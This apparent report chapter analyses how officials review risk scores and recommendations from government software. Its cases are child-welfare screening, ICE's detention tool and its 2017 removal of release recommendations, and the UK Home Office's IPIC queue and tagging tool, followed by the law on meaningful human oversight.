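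This explanation is plausible but unproven. Changes in a few words do not show that a team reasoned better, and Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded staff to consider the family's history.

They also asked whether staff should have followed the score more closely. When teams could not see the score, the children they screened out who would have scored 20 later experienced harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, compared with only 0.1 when teams could see it. A default of investigating the highest-scoring cases, like Allegheny County's, might therefore have helped teams that could not see the score. It would probably have added little for teams that could, because they were already finding most of the children in danger. This comparison covers few children, and its p-value is 0.070.

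The trial gives some sign that the score reduced unnecessary investigations of Black families. Without the score, teams investigated Black children with below-median scores far more often than other children with similar scores, but the rates were comparable when teams saw it. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

Elsewhere, staff did respond to the score itself. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomly gave supervisors in Northampton County a score alongside the usual records for some of 4,752 children referred to the agency. Foster care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell. Here the score seems to have helped by directing attention to the children it ranked highest.

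Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large western county where a technical limit meant that screening teams could see the score in the morning but not in the afternoon. They found an effect at the other end of the risk scale from the Douglas trial. Morning teams became somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk reports, with no similar effect on higher-risk ones. Together, the two studies suggest that scores mostly change decisions at the extremes, as we would expect if staff ignore mid-range scores.

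The timing of the score may also matter. In the hospital trial, the score could influence the whole discussion, whereas a Douglas team had to reconsider a decision it had just made. This could explain why so few Douglas teams changed their minds, but the two counties differed in other ways, and nobody seems to have randomly varied when teams see the score. Showing the score last keeps it from anchoring the team's first view. A county could get the same benefit by having each member write down an initial view before the team sees the score and discusses the case.

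The effects in the western county also faded over time. The Douglas County recordings date from soon after the tool arrived, so if staff there lost interest in the same way, the recordings may show them when they were most attentive to it.

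## US immigration detention: removing "release" from the recommendations

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people it believes it can deport, then decides whether to hold them while their cases proceed. Since 2012 it has used software called the Risk Classification Assessment to advise on these decisions. Unlike the tool in Douglas County, which gave staff a score but no recommended action, this one gives officers a recommendation, and ICE has repeatedly rewritten the rules that produce it. In June 2017 ICE stopped the tool from ever recommending release, and the share of people released fell by about half.

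### From points to a recommendation

In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) reconstructed the tool's rules from more than 1,700 pages of government records. They needed freedom of information requests and a lawsuit to get the records, because ICE's parent department first replied that it had none describing the scoring.

An officer runs the tool shortly after an arrest. The officer first records any special vulnerability, such as serious illness or pregnancy, and the tool then checks whether the law requires detention, for example because of certain convictions. For everyone else, ICE can choose release under supervision, release on bond (a payment that lets the person leave detention) or detention without bond.

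The tool then calculates two scores. The public safety score comes mainly from criminal records and depends on how serious, numerous and recent the offences are. The flight score comes mainly from an interview. Under the original rules, it rose by 2 points if a person had no stable address and fell by 2 if they had a US citizen spouse or child. Each score is classed as low, medium or high, and a grid turns the two levels into one of four results: release, detain with the option of bond, detain without bond, or "supervisor to determine".

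At first the tool recommended release only for people with low scores for both public safety and flight risk, and a low flight score required several ties to the community. For people it considered eligible for bond, it added the two scores and multiplied the total by $1,000. Someone with a 6 for public safety and a 2 for flight would get a recommended bond of $8,000.

The officer can disagree with the recommendation but must give reasons. A supervisor then makes the final decision and must write a justification for any override. The supervisor may open the list of factors behind the scores but doesn't have to. The recommendation "Supervisor to determine" sets no default, so the supervisor can choose either way without explaining the choice. People who stay in detention can ask an immigration judge for a bond hearing, but this can take weeks, and neither they nor the judge see the tool's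 recommendation.

It is unclear how well the scores measure risk. Evans and Koulish asked for the data behind the choice of factors and their weights but received none. Some of the weights also look inconsistent. A drink-driving charge, even without a conviction, added 7 points to the detention score, the same as a kidnapping charge. Yet the tool treated drink-driving as a minor offence when setting the security level of the same person's detention. An officer who overrode the tool may therefore not have been rejecting a good prediction.

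### Editing the tool until supervisors agreed

In February 2013, within a month of the national launch, supervisors were overriding 25% of the tool's recommendations. The most common reason was that the tool mistakenly recommended bond for people in expedited removal, a fast deportation process in which detention is mandatory. ICE corrected the tool within about six months.

The second most common reason was drink-driving. Some field offices automatically detained people with a drink-driving record, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. In about 30% of drink-driving cases, supervisors changed a recommendation of bond to detention without bond. ICE told staff that the tool did not replace local bond policy, and planned to change the scoring if necessary.

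In January 2014 ICE introduced a new version and told field offices that it expected supervisors to override less often. It treated possession of most drugs as more serious and lowered the scores at which someone became a medium or high risk to public safety. It was also more lenient in some ways, giving more credit for family and property and recommending release for some people with a medium flight risk. According to Evans and Koulish, ICE based the tougher scores on supervisors' past decisions to detain, not on evidence that people with low scores had gone on to commit crimes.

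Another version, in February 2015, followed the Obama administration's new deportation priorities. It gave 14 flight-risk points to anyone who had entered without permission after 1 January 2014, and 9 points were enough to be rated a high flight risk. It no longer counted most of the earlier signs of flight risk, such as having skipped bail, and it stopped recommending bond for anyone.

To see the effect of these edits, suppose police stop someone for driving without a licence and hand the driver over to ICE. The driver has one conviction for the same offence from two years ago, entered the country long before 2014, and owns the home where the family, including a child who is a US citizen, has lived for years.

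| Rules in force from | Public safety score | Flight score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | 4 (low) | −5 (low) | Release |
| January 2014 | 4 (medium) | −12 (low) | Supervisor to determine |
| February 2015 | 0 (low) | −4 (low) | Release |

The driver's history is the same in every row. Detaining this driver would have been an override in 2013 but not in 2014. ICE could therefore lower its override rate without any supervisor deciding differently. If the driver had arrived after the start of 2014, the 2015 rules would have given a high flight score of 10 and again left the decision to the supervisor.

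### Which ratings officers disputed

*The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo 2019) covers 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the tool. The paper measures how often officers recorded a disagreement, which it calls dissent. The table compares two versions that ICE used for long periods.

| Version | Dissent when the public safety rating was low | Dissent when it was high |
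|---|---|---|
| 2.3, in use after the 2012 election | 32.6% | 17.8% |
| 6.3, in use before the 2016 election | 20.3% | 1.7% |

(A figure caption in the paper swaps the 17.8% and the 20.3%, but its regression tables give the values shown here.)

Officers disputed low ratings more often than high ones in both periods, and by 2016 they hardly ever disputed a high one. We would expect this pattern if they feared wrongly releasing someone more than wrongly detaining someone. Koulish and Calvo say the Obama administration wanted the opposite and meant the tool as a nudge towards less detention.

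The researchers split the gap between the two dissent rates into a part that differences between the cases could explain and a remainder, which they call "punitive bias". The remainder grew from 4.7 of the gap's 14.9 percentage points in the earlier version to 9.9 of 18.6 in the later one. The name is strong, because the remainder includes everything the researchers did not measure. Officers may have known relevant facts that the tool ignored, such as a threat to national security. But it is hard to see why such facts would have become so much more important by 2016.

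Dissent also changed within versions, falling from 30% to just over 15% under version 2.3 in the year after the 2012 election. Koulish and Calvo suggest that officers and the tool may have adjusted to each other. But ICE was introducing the tool to new offices until January 2013 and fixed the expedited removal error during the same year, so a change in officers' thinking may explain only part of the fall.

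Under version 6.3, officers' rate of dissent rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached, so they can't have been getting used to the tool. The rate rose partly because more people with a high flight risk but a low public safety risk were entering the system. After allowing for the mix of cases, Koulish and Calvo still found more punitive bias closer to the election.

They also looked at dissent around Monday 26 September 2016, when the ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump. Over the surrounding 44 days, officers disputed 26% of low public safety ratings. They disputed 43.5% on the Tuesday after the endorsement and 53.1% on the Wednesday. There were only about 115 such ratings a day, so a few busy offices could have had a large effect. In a statistical model that allowed for trends before and after the endorsement, its estimated effect on the gap was 4.6 points, with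 a standard error of 2.3, so the result was barely significant. The timing suggests that politics may have caused the spike. If so, some officers were using the dissent box to protest against the administration rather than to correct individual scores.

### The change of 5 June 2017

On 5 June 2017, under the Trump administration, ICE removed release from the tool's recommendations, so it could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE also cut those referrals by two-thirds. After these changes, the tool recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

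Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured the effect with regression discontinuity in time, which compares decisions just before a date with decisions just after it. Gradual changes, such as a shift in whom ICE arrests, should make little difference over such a short time. If releases drop suddenly on the day the software changes, the software change is the most likely cause, provided nothing else relevant happened that day.

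Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5% after the change. Hausman found that officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before. The people ICE arrested had not suddenly become more dangerous, so if officers had been deciding each case on its merits and using the tool only as advice, they would have overridden many of the new detention recommendations.

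Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release someone but almost none of its recommendations to detain. For people ICE might have released, a recommendation to detain was therefore close to a final decision. Judges in US courts, by contrast, often override advice to detain.

Supervisors strengthened this effect. After the change, they became more likely to overrule officers who tried to release someone against the tool's advice. Supervisory review at ICE, which might be expected to catch cases where an officer had followed the tool too readily, instead cancelled some of the officers' attempts to depart from it.

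This behaviour looks like automation bias, but officers may have been deliberately following what they took to be policy. ICE officers answer to their supervisors, and an officer who noticed that the tool no longer recommended release could reasonably have concluded that management wanted fewer releases. Hausman suggests that the near absence of overrides might reflect officers' lack of independence. Training officers to question software would not help much if they were knowingly following a policy.

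Hausman also could not determine which part of the change mattered most, because ICE altered the flight scores as well as the recommendations. The cut in referrals to supervisors could itself reduce releases, even among people the tool would not have recommended for release before the change. Suppose supervisors release 30 of every 100 people the tool refers to them. If the tool instead refers only 33 of those people and recommends detention for the other 67, and supervisors almost never override that advice, releases fall from 30 to about 10. The measured effect would also include the effect of any instruction that ICE sent to its field offices on the same day.

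The data contained no demographic details, so Hausman could not test whether the change affected some nationalities or racial groups more than others.

### New York before and after the change

In New York, officers began detaining more low-risk people before the software changed. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) analysed records from ICE's New York City field office. In February 2017, Homeland Security Secretary John Kelly told officers to treat all immigration violations alike, regardless of criminal history or risk. The override rate for people with a low public safety rating rose from about 15% that month to almost 40% in May.

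Overrides then fell quickly in June. The tool no longer recommended release, so detaining a low-risk person no longer counted as an override, and the drop doesn't show that officers had come to trust the tool. Koulish and Evans report that ICE judged the tool by its override rate, and by that measure the change would have looked like an improvement.

The New York figures are consistent with Hausman's result, because a gradual rise in the spring would not produce a sudden national drop in releases on 5 June. They also suggest that in some places the new version made official what officers were already doing.

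The table covers about 20,000 New York cases in which the law did not require detention.

| Year | Tool recommended release | ICE released the person without bond | ICE set a bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.2% | 18.6% | 21.6% |
| 2014 | 7.4% | 26.1% | 14.3% |
| 2015 | 4.2% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| 2016 | 5.4% | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| 2017 | 5.0% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| 2018 | 0% | 1.5% | less than 0.1% |

Releases in New York fell most in 2015, two years before the tool lost its release option. Much of that drop may reflect whom ICE was arresting. The number of cases halved between 2014 and 2015 as the agency concentrated on its new priorities, and the share of people detained without bond who had a high public safety rating rose from 33% to 58%.

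Changes in who was arrested can't easily explain why bonds almost disappeared, however. The New York office set 559 bonds in 2014, 45 in 2015 and one in 2016. The law still allowed ICE to set them, but the tool had stopped recommending them in February 2015. Perhaps supervisors stopped considering an option that the tool no longer recommended, or managers told them not to use it. Release also almost disappeared later, after ICE removed it from the recommendations.

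By 2018, a person's risk level made little difference to whether ICE detained them without bond in New York. Among people rated low risk for both public safety and flight, ICE detained 61% without bond in 2016, 86% in 2017 and 96% in 2018. Among people rated high risk for both, the rate in 2018 was 99%.

### How the change became public

ICE could make this change without announcing a new policy, because few people outside the agency could see the tool's recommendations. The public learned of it a year later, from a Reuters investigation in June 2018. *ICE’s Bond Algorithm Has One Response* (2018), an article about the investigation on the legal news site Above the Law, reports that the number of people without a criminal history whom ICE booked into detention tripled in 2017, to more than 43,000. The software can't have caused all of that rise, because ICE changed it partway through the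 year and had already begun to arrest more low-risk people.

The New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders challenged the practice in court in 2020. Adi Robertson reported in The Verge that the two groups accused ICE of rigging the tool to create a secret policy of releasing nobody.

The legal argument is about what counts as an individual decision. Federal rules require ICE to consider whether each person in this group is dangerous or likely to flee. ICE formally did this, because a supervisor made the final decision in every case. Koulish and Evans argue that officers can't have been weighing individual risk when they detained nearly everyone, including the people their tool rated safest. Their figures are strong evidence that risk no longer determined who stayed in detention, but they can't show how carefully a supervisor considered any particular file.

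Hausman concludes more generally that agencies should be as open about policy changes made through software as they are about other policy changes. If ICE had published an order to halve releases, lawyers and members of Congress could have contested it at once. The tool's new recommendations had about the same effect, but they looked like assessments of individual people.

### The 2024 audit

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported on the tool in June 2024. According to a summary in the trade publication HSToday, *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*, the tool recommended detention for 339,478 people in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and ICE released 11,754 of them, about 3%. Overrides towards release were therefore still rare five years after Hausman's study period.

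Staff had to explain overrides, but when auditors checked the written reasons in a sample of 266 of these releases, they found that 190, or 71%, lacked sufficient justification. A poor explanation doesn't prove that the decision was wrong. ICE had funding for an average of 25,000 detention beds a day, so it may have released some people for lack of space.

Nearly all of the people released against the tool's advice (11,608) were rated a high flight risk, while only 328 were rated a high public safety risk. If the 2015 scoring was still in force, many of the flight ratings may have reflected little more than a recent arrival in the country. The figures in the summary show how often staff gave weak reasons for releasing someone, but not how often they detained someone who could safely have been released.

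ICE failed to run the tool for 43% of detained people in the 2022 financial year and 33% in 2023. The Newark and New York offices assessed everyone in 2023, but Houston assessed 31% and Denver 25%. Officers in San Antonio believed that every person in custody needed an assessment, while officers in Houston said that each office could "do things their way". An override rate calculated only from completed assessments leaves out the cases in which staff did not run the tool.

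The auditors blamed a lack of oversight. The office responsible for the tool disbanded in January 2017 and ICE did not give the job to another, so nobody was formally responsible for overseeing the tool when ICE removed the release recommendation five months later. The inspector general recommended that ICE put an office in charge and write a formal policy on when to use the tool and how to justify an override. ICE agreed to both, and the inspector general has since closed the policy recommendation.

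## UK immigration enforcement: a queue that presents one case at a time

The UK Home Office uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to find people who may be ready for an enforcement step, such as preparing their removal. IPIC is used earlier in the process than the US detention tool, which advises on people officers have already arrested. It picks people out of the department's records, proposes an action for each and queues them for a caseworker, who can accept or reject the recommendation. Rejecting takes more steps than accepting. The Home Office does not appear to have published how often caseworkers reject recommendations, so the dispute over IPIC is mainly about its design and whether the law would treat the caseworker's review as a human decision.

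### From a manager's filters to the next case

Most of what outsiders know about IPIC comes from redacted manuals that the Home Office released in October 2024, after a year of requests from Privacy International, a campaign group in London. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint to the UK's data protection regulator, pieces together six uses. The Home Office uses IPIC to prepare removals, to follow up failed applications under the scheme that let EU citizens stay after Brexit, and to choose who can report to officials digitally. It also uses IPIC for people who report in person, for people who have lost contact, and for sharing records with bodies such as the health service, which may then charge someone for treatment. The Home Office told inspectors that the possible actions for people who report in person included "detention on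 reporting".

IPIC uses fixed rules to include or exclude people based on facts in their records, which cover offences, travel documents, barriers to removal, health markers and, for some people, GPS tracking data. The resulting queue ranks people by priority, not predicted risk. The software does not learn from past cases, and the Home Office says that any scores it uses do not predict behaviour.

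The Home Office's *Returns Preparation 2 Service Reference Manual* (2023), written for managers, describes how a case reaches a caseworker. A manager (a level of access to the software, not necessarily a senior post) creates a work group for one type of action and adds caseworkers to it. The manager then sets filters, which can limit the group's cases by region, or by the person's age, nationality or the dates between which they are due to report. The Home Office has redacted several other filters.

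Next, the manager chooses one way to prioritise the cases and allocates them. The software can update the group's queue automatically, adding people whose records start to meet the criteria and removing those whose records no longer do. A function called "Get next" then gives cases to caseworkers in the order the manager chose. The Home Office has redacted the ordering options too.

A caseworker who uses "Get next" sees one case at a time instead of a list. This means no case gets extra attention for being near the top, as might happen in a fingerprint search, and the caseworker can't skip to a more suitable case further down, as Boston's restaurant inspectors could. The queue has most of its influence before anyone opens a file, because managers and rules determine whose case the caseworker gets.

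Suppose 1,000 people meet the rules for some action, 100 of them share a nationality, and caseworkers can review 200 cases a week. In random order, they would review about 20 people of that nationality in the first week. If a manager filters the queue to that nationality, they will review all 100. If they accept half of the recommendations either way, they will accept 50 for people of that nationality instead of about 10. Those people are then five times as likely to face action that week, even though the caseworkers treat every file alike and their acceptance rate has not changed.

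Such a filter can have a practical reason. According to Privacy International, the Home Office's equality assessment mentions using filters to find people for charter flights, which usually go to particular countries. The campaign group argues that filtering by nationality may still amount to direct discrimination. Whether or not it does, checking how caseworkers handle individual files would not reveal the filter's effect.

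### Accepting takes fewer steps than rejecting

Before deciding, caseworkers must check the person's details in IPIC and in the Home Office's main case database, Atlas. The Home Office manual then gives different steps for each choice.

| Choice | Steps in IPIC | How long the case stays on its tab |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Click "Accept", then "Submit" to confirm that any updates are in the case records | 5 days |
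| Reject | Click "Reject", tick one or more reasons, explain them, click "Confirm" | 20 days |
| Place on hold | Click "Place on hold", select a reason, explain it, click "Confirm" | Until someone changes it |

Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, an article about the manuals, argues that this design pushes officials towards accepting because they have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance. The article is right that caseworkers must tick a reason for a rejection, but it overstates how much they must write. The January 2023 manual for managers lists a written explanation as a step, but Privacy International's detailed account of the removals manuals, which include a February 2023 version for caseworkers, describes the text box as optional. A caseworker can apparently reject a case by ticking "reason not listed" and writing nothing.

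The extra effort inside IPIC is therefore small, perhaps a few seconds, and much less than getting a supervisor's approval, as Allegheny County requires. The work outside IPIC may matter more. After rejecting a case, caseworkers should update other systems where necessary so that IPIC does not recommend the same person again. After accepting one, they still have to enter the action in the main case system. A caseworker who wanted to avoid work might therefore choose either option, depending on the case.

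The Home Office sensibly asks caseworkers to explain rejections so that it can find faults in the rules or data. But acceptances come with no explanation, so a manager reviewing the record can't tell a careful acceptance from a careless one. Asking caseworkers to tick which facts they had checked, whichever way they decided, would make the effort of accepting and rejecting more equal and record what they checked in both cases.

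Privacy International also objects that caseworkers have 20 days to accept a case they rejected, but only five days to reverse an acceptance in IPIC. The manual does not explain the difference. The shorter period might matter less than it seems, because a caseworker could still stop the action in the main case system.

Checking Atlas is a limited safeguard because IPIC draws on the same Home Office records, whereas screeners in Allegheny County could compare a wrong score with correct records. An IPIC caseworker can spot a recommendation based on out-of-date information, but if Atlas contains the wrong immigration status, checking it will only confirm the mistake. According to *Automating the hostile environment*, Home Office records have listed thousands of people with the wrong name, photograph or status.

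Staff who notice a mistake also need a way to correct it. *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, reports that border staff lacked one in a different Home Office system, a watch list called Helios. They could not amend records themselves after Helios replaced an older system in October 2024. In the first ten days, they sent 87 requests for corrections to a team that could no longer make them. The Home Office introduced a temporary way to report errors a year later. In the meantime, wrong records had led staff to hold people for extra checks.

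### What acceptance rates could show

IPIC counts how many recommendations caseworkers accept, reject or place on hold. Any user of the removals version can download a report that also shows who made each decision, when, and whether someone later changed it. The example report in the manual contains only dummy data. The Home Office must at least be able to produce the real figures, but there seems to be no public acceptance rate for any of IPIC's uses.

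Privacy International quotes the Home Office's evaluation of its pilot as reporting an "increased accepted rate" compared with the previous way of working, and treats this as a sign of rubber-stamping. The rate could equally have risen because IPIC picked more suitable cases. If caseworkers used to find 40% of cases unsuitable, and better rules cut this to 20%, careful reviewers would accept more. The evaluation also found that people who rejected cases chose "not listed" as the reason disproportionately often, which makes the reasons less useful for finding faults. It recommended changing the list.

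In the version for sharing records with other agencies, managers check a sample of both accepted and rejected cases and can reverse the decisions. They are also supposed to alert the team that runs the rules if caseworkers have rejected "too many" cases. This could put pressure on caseworkers to accept, or it could be the quickest way to find a faulty rule. The Home Office told the ICO that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections, which suggests the alert is meant to find faulty rules, but caseworkers who know that rejections trigger an alert may still feel pressure to accept. An alert for unusually few rejections would help to catch careless acceptances.

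The Home Office could test whether caseworkers read the files by occasionally putting cases the rules had not selected into the queue, with a check to ensure that nothing happened to the people involved. If caseworkers accepted these cases about as often as real recommendations, they would probably not be reading the files. If they rejected nearly all of them, a high acceptance rate for real recommendations would be much more reassuring.

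### A tagging tool that could not recommend removing the tag

The Home Office built a separate tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, for people it tracks by GPS while they face deportation, usually after a criminal conviction. Officials must review each person's tracking every three months. From November 2022, the tool recommended either keeping the person on an ankle tag or moving them to a handheld device, which also tracks them all day and prompts them for fingerprints several times a day.

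The tool first gives the person a harm score based on their offence. The score places them in one of five tiers, each with a minimum period on an ankle tag and another on a handheld device. For someone in the second-highest tier, typically with a six-year sentence, the minimums are 12 months on the tag and 30 on the handheld device. The caseworker enters other facts, such as health problems, missed appointments and failures to charge the tag. The tool then returns "green" for a move to the handheld device or "red" for staying on the ankle tag.

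The tool has no result for ending tracking, although officials are supposed to consider that too. This resembles ICE's removal of "release" from its recommendations, after which releases fell sharply. Home Office figures in the complaint show 1,768 reviews between 22 May and 14 August 2023, when the department says it used the tool in every case. Officials ended tracking in about 16 of them (0.9%).

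This does not show that the missing option kept people on tags. The law requires the Home Office to track people in this group unless doing so would be impractical or would breach their human rights, so officials might have ended tracking just as rarely without the tool. A comparison with reviews from before November 2022 would help show whether the tool made a difference, but the complaint doesn't include one.

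The extra checks also favour the stricter choice. An authorising officer must approve a caseworker's decision to move someone to a handheld device, and can send the case back. If the caseworker keeps the person on an ankle tag, the manuals mention only a report on the outcome and any feedback. These checks are therefore less likely to catch harsh mistakes than lenient ones.

The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023 because it had too little evidence that the tool saved time. Privacy International disputes this, citing a May 2024 letter in which the Home Office told a tag wearer's lawyers that a support tool had informed a review. But the published complaint redacts the review's date, so the review may have happened while the tool was officially in use. In January 2025, the Home Office's bail policy still said that officials "may have access" to such a tool.

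### The regulator and the outside contractor

The Home Office's main defence of IPIC is that a person reviews every recommendation that would affect a migrant. In the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the department adds that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, and that accepting one does not carry out the action. It says IPIC only suggests which case to work on next and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail.

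The ICO accepted this account in November 2024, including the statement that IPIC involves no profiling. But it was ruling only that the Home Office could keep parts of the manuals secret under freedom of information law. It did not investigate whether caseworkers' reviews complied with data protection law. According to Privacy International, the Home Office's own data protection assessment from March 2023 contradicts the statement about profiling, because it accepts that IPIC involves profiling that could have legal or similarly significant effects on people.

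The Home Office describes IPIC as a way to organise work, which is accurate but incomplete. For example, IPIC can recommend that officials detain a person who comes to report as a condition of bail, though it does not decide whether someone gets bail. A caseworker who accepts that recommendation moves the person closer to detention but does not yet detain them.

When asked whether it developed IPIC's rules internally or through a third party, the department said internally. Privacy International found a contract with BJSS, a private technology company, to design and build software to expand IPIC. The contract ran from April 2021 to March 2022. It lists "recommending interventions" among the tool's capabilities and defines interventions as tasks to help remove a person from the UK. The department's answer and the contract could both be accurate if officials wrote the rules and BJSS built the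 software that applies them. A contractor that designs the accept and reject screens still helps determine how much effort each choice takes.

Privacy International filed its complaint about both tools on 18 August 2025. It asked the ICO to order the Home Office to stop using personal data in them, or at least to make them comply with the law and tell people how they work. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was looking into the complaint. More than a year later, the ICO seems not to have published a decision. Its Helios reprimand of November 2026 concerned a different system. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics had threatened the ICO with legal action for ignoring thousands of other complaints, so the delay may have little to do with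 the merits of this one.

IPIC appears to still be in use. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, lists it among the tools the Home Office is testing or using to prioritise and assess cases.

### Sorting visa applications

An earlier Home Office tool, used from 2015, rated visa applications red, amber or green, partly on the basis of nationality. Staff examined red applications more closely. The legal group Foxglove and the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants challenged the tool in court, arguing that it discriminated by nationality and reinforced its own ratings, because past refusals made later applicants from the same country look riskier. The Home Office withdrew it in August 2020, before the court could rule.

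Such a loop can start even when applicants from different countries pose the same risk. Suppose that 10% of applicants from each of two countries have a disqualifying problem. Staff find 80% of these problems when they look closely and 40% when they don't. If they look closely only at applicants from the first country, they will refuse 8% of applicants from that country and 4% from the other. Anyone who uses these refusal rates to set the ratings will conclude that the first country is twice as risky.

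The Home Office replaced the colours with a system that sorts visit visa applications into "complex" and "non-complex", according to its staff guidance, *Complexity Application Routing Solution Visits* (2023). A complexity label sounds less like advice to refuse than a colour did, although an officer could still read it that way. In *An inspection of visit visa operations December 2022 to January 2023* (2023), the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration found that staff generally decided applications on their individual merits, but that the Home Office did too little routine checking of whether the sorting worked.

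Canada uses software to sort visitor visa applications, but the software does not refuse anyone or recommend refusal. The immigration department started with online applications from China and India in 2018 and later extended the system to the rest of the world. The software can find that a routine applicant meets the eligibility requirements without an officer reviewing that part. An officer still checks for reasons to keep the person out, such as a criminal record. Applications the software can't approve go to an officer for a full decision.

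This system may mistakenly let someone through too easily, but anyone it mistakenly fails to approve goes to an officer, who can still say yes. That protects applicants better than a red rating, but only if officers treat the remaining files neutrally. An officer who can see that the software did not approve an application might take this as a warning, even though nobody intended it as one. Hiding the software's grouping from officers would prevent this, but they could still learn over time that the easy cases rarely reach them.

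### When a review counts as a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. The UK kept this rule when it left the EU. Because the rule covers only solely automated decisions, an agency can avoid it by having a person make the decision, which raises the question of how much that person must do.

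European regulators said in 2018 guidelines that human review must be meaningful, not a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An Amsterdam appeal court applied similar tests to Uber in 2023. Uber said that staff investigated before it dismissed drivers for suspected fraud, but the court called the review little more than a "symbolic act". It found that the staff had not examined everything relevant, that drivers could not give their side, and that Uber had not shown that the staff were qualified.

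IPIC's caseworkers have some of what these standards require. They can reject a recommendation, and the Home Office tells them to consult records beyond the on-screen summary. But the manuals give little guidance on how to weigh factors such as a person's health and the likelihood of removing them soon, and the person has no opportunity to respond to the recommendation. Privacy International argues that this makes the review inadequate. The manuals alone aren't enough to determine whether that is true, because staff might follow other guidance or do more than the manuals require.

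The EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some scores in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no protection from either company, because the lender could say that a person made the decision and the agency could say that it made none.

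The SCHUFA ruling fits the tagging tool's harm score better than it fits IPIC. According to the manuals, the score sets the minimum time on an ankle tag, and caseworkers only check that the time has passed. They don't appear to have any way to change the score. Caseworkers using IPIC can reject its proposals, so a court would need to know how heavily they rely on them in practice. The unpublished acceptance rates would be relevant evidence but not enough on their own. UK courts may take the ruling into account but don't have to follow it, because it came after the UK left the EU.

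The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since changed the UK rule, so that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act generally loosens the limits on solely automated decisions, provided that people can learn about them, respond, contest them and ask for a human to step in. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Both Home Office tools use such data, and Privacy International argues that they lack meaningful human involvement and would therefore break the new rules as well.

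Neither version of the rule deals well with a queue. In the example of the 100 people who share a nationality, a caseworker could review every file thoroughly and satisfy any test of meaningful involvement, but the filter would still have exposed those people to enforcement sooner than others. Putting a person in the queue is arguably a significant decision in itself, but that is harder to show than for a credit score that leads to a refusal. Equality law may allow a more direct challenge because it can address the filter itself.

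The EU's AI Act instead regulates the design of a system before anyone uses it on a case. Article 14 requires developers to build "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The high-risk category includes some tools for assessing migrants and visa applications. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems used for listed purposes such as migration, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

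The Act doesn't govern the Home Office's use of IPIC in the UK. Even an EU country could argue that similar software falls outside it, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only follow rules written by people. A tool can affect people in the same way whether it learned its rules or officials wrote them, so the definition may exclude some software that needs as much oversight as the systems it covers.

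### Whether people can provide the oversight that the law expects

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that such laws rest on a mistaken assumption. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. They generally assume that officials can notice when an algorithm is wrong and override it in the right cases. Green reads the evidence as showing that people mostly can't do this reliably. They defer to bad advice, reject good advice, and sometimes introduce their own biases. Warning them about automation bias does not enable them to avoid it.

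Green adds that a human reviewer can make matters worse by making a poor tool seem safe. An agency might adopt software it would never allow to act alone, reasoning that a caseworker will catch the errors. When the caseworker misses one, the agency can blame the caseworker instead of the people who bought or designed the tool. On this view, the Home Office's assurance that a person reviews every recommendation should carry little weight until the department shows what those reviews achieve.

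Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would review both before the agency could go ahead. Green does not propose letting the software decide alone. For IPIC, the proposal would mean publishing tests of how many unsuitable recommendations caseworkers catch, as well as the instructions for rejecting one.

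Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful about individual reviewers. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out conditions under which oversight can work. The overseer needs enough power to change what happens, enough understanding of the situation, the self-control to act on it, and intentions that suit the role. An IPIC caseworker has the power to reject a case, but it is unclear how much caseworkers know about the rules, and a large backlog could weaken their self-control. An agency can improve some of these conditions by giving caseworkers better information and lighter workloads.

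Allegheny County's screeners did not blindly follow wrong scores, which gives this reply some support. But Green could accept that result, because it comes from the kind of testing Green wants agencies to do. The disagreement is mainly about what agencies should have to prove before they rely on human review. An official who catches errors in one setting may miss them in another, so the performance of screeners at a well-staffed child abuse hotline is weak evidence of how a caseworker in London with a queue to clear will perform.

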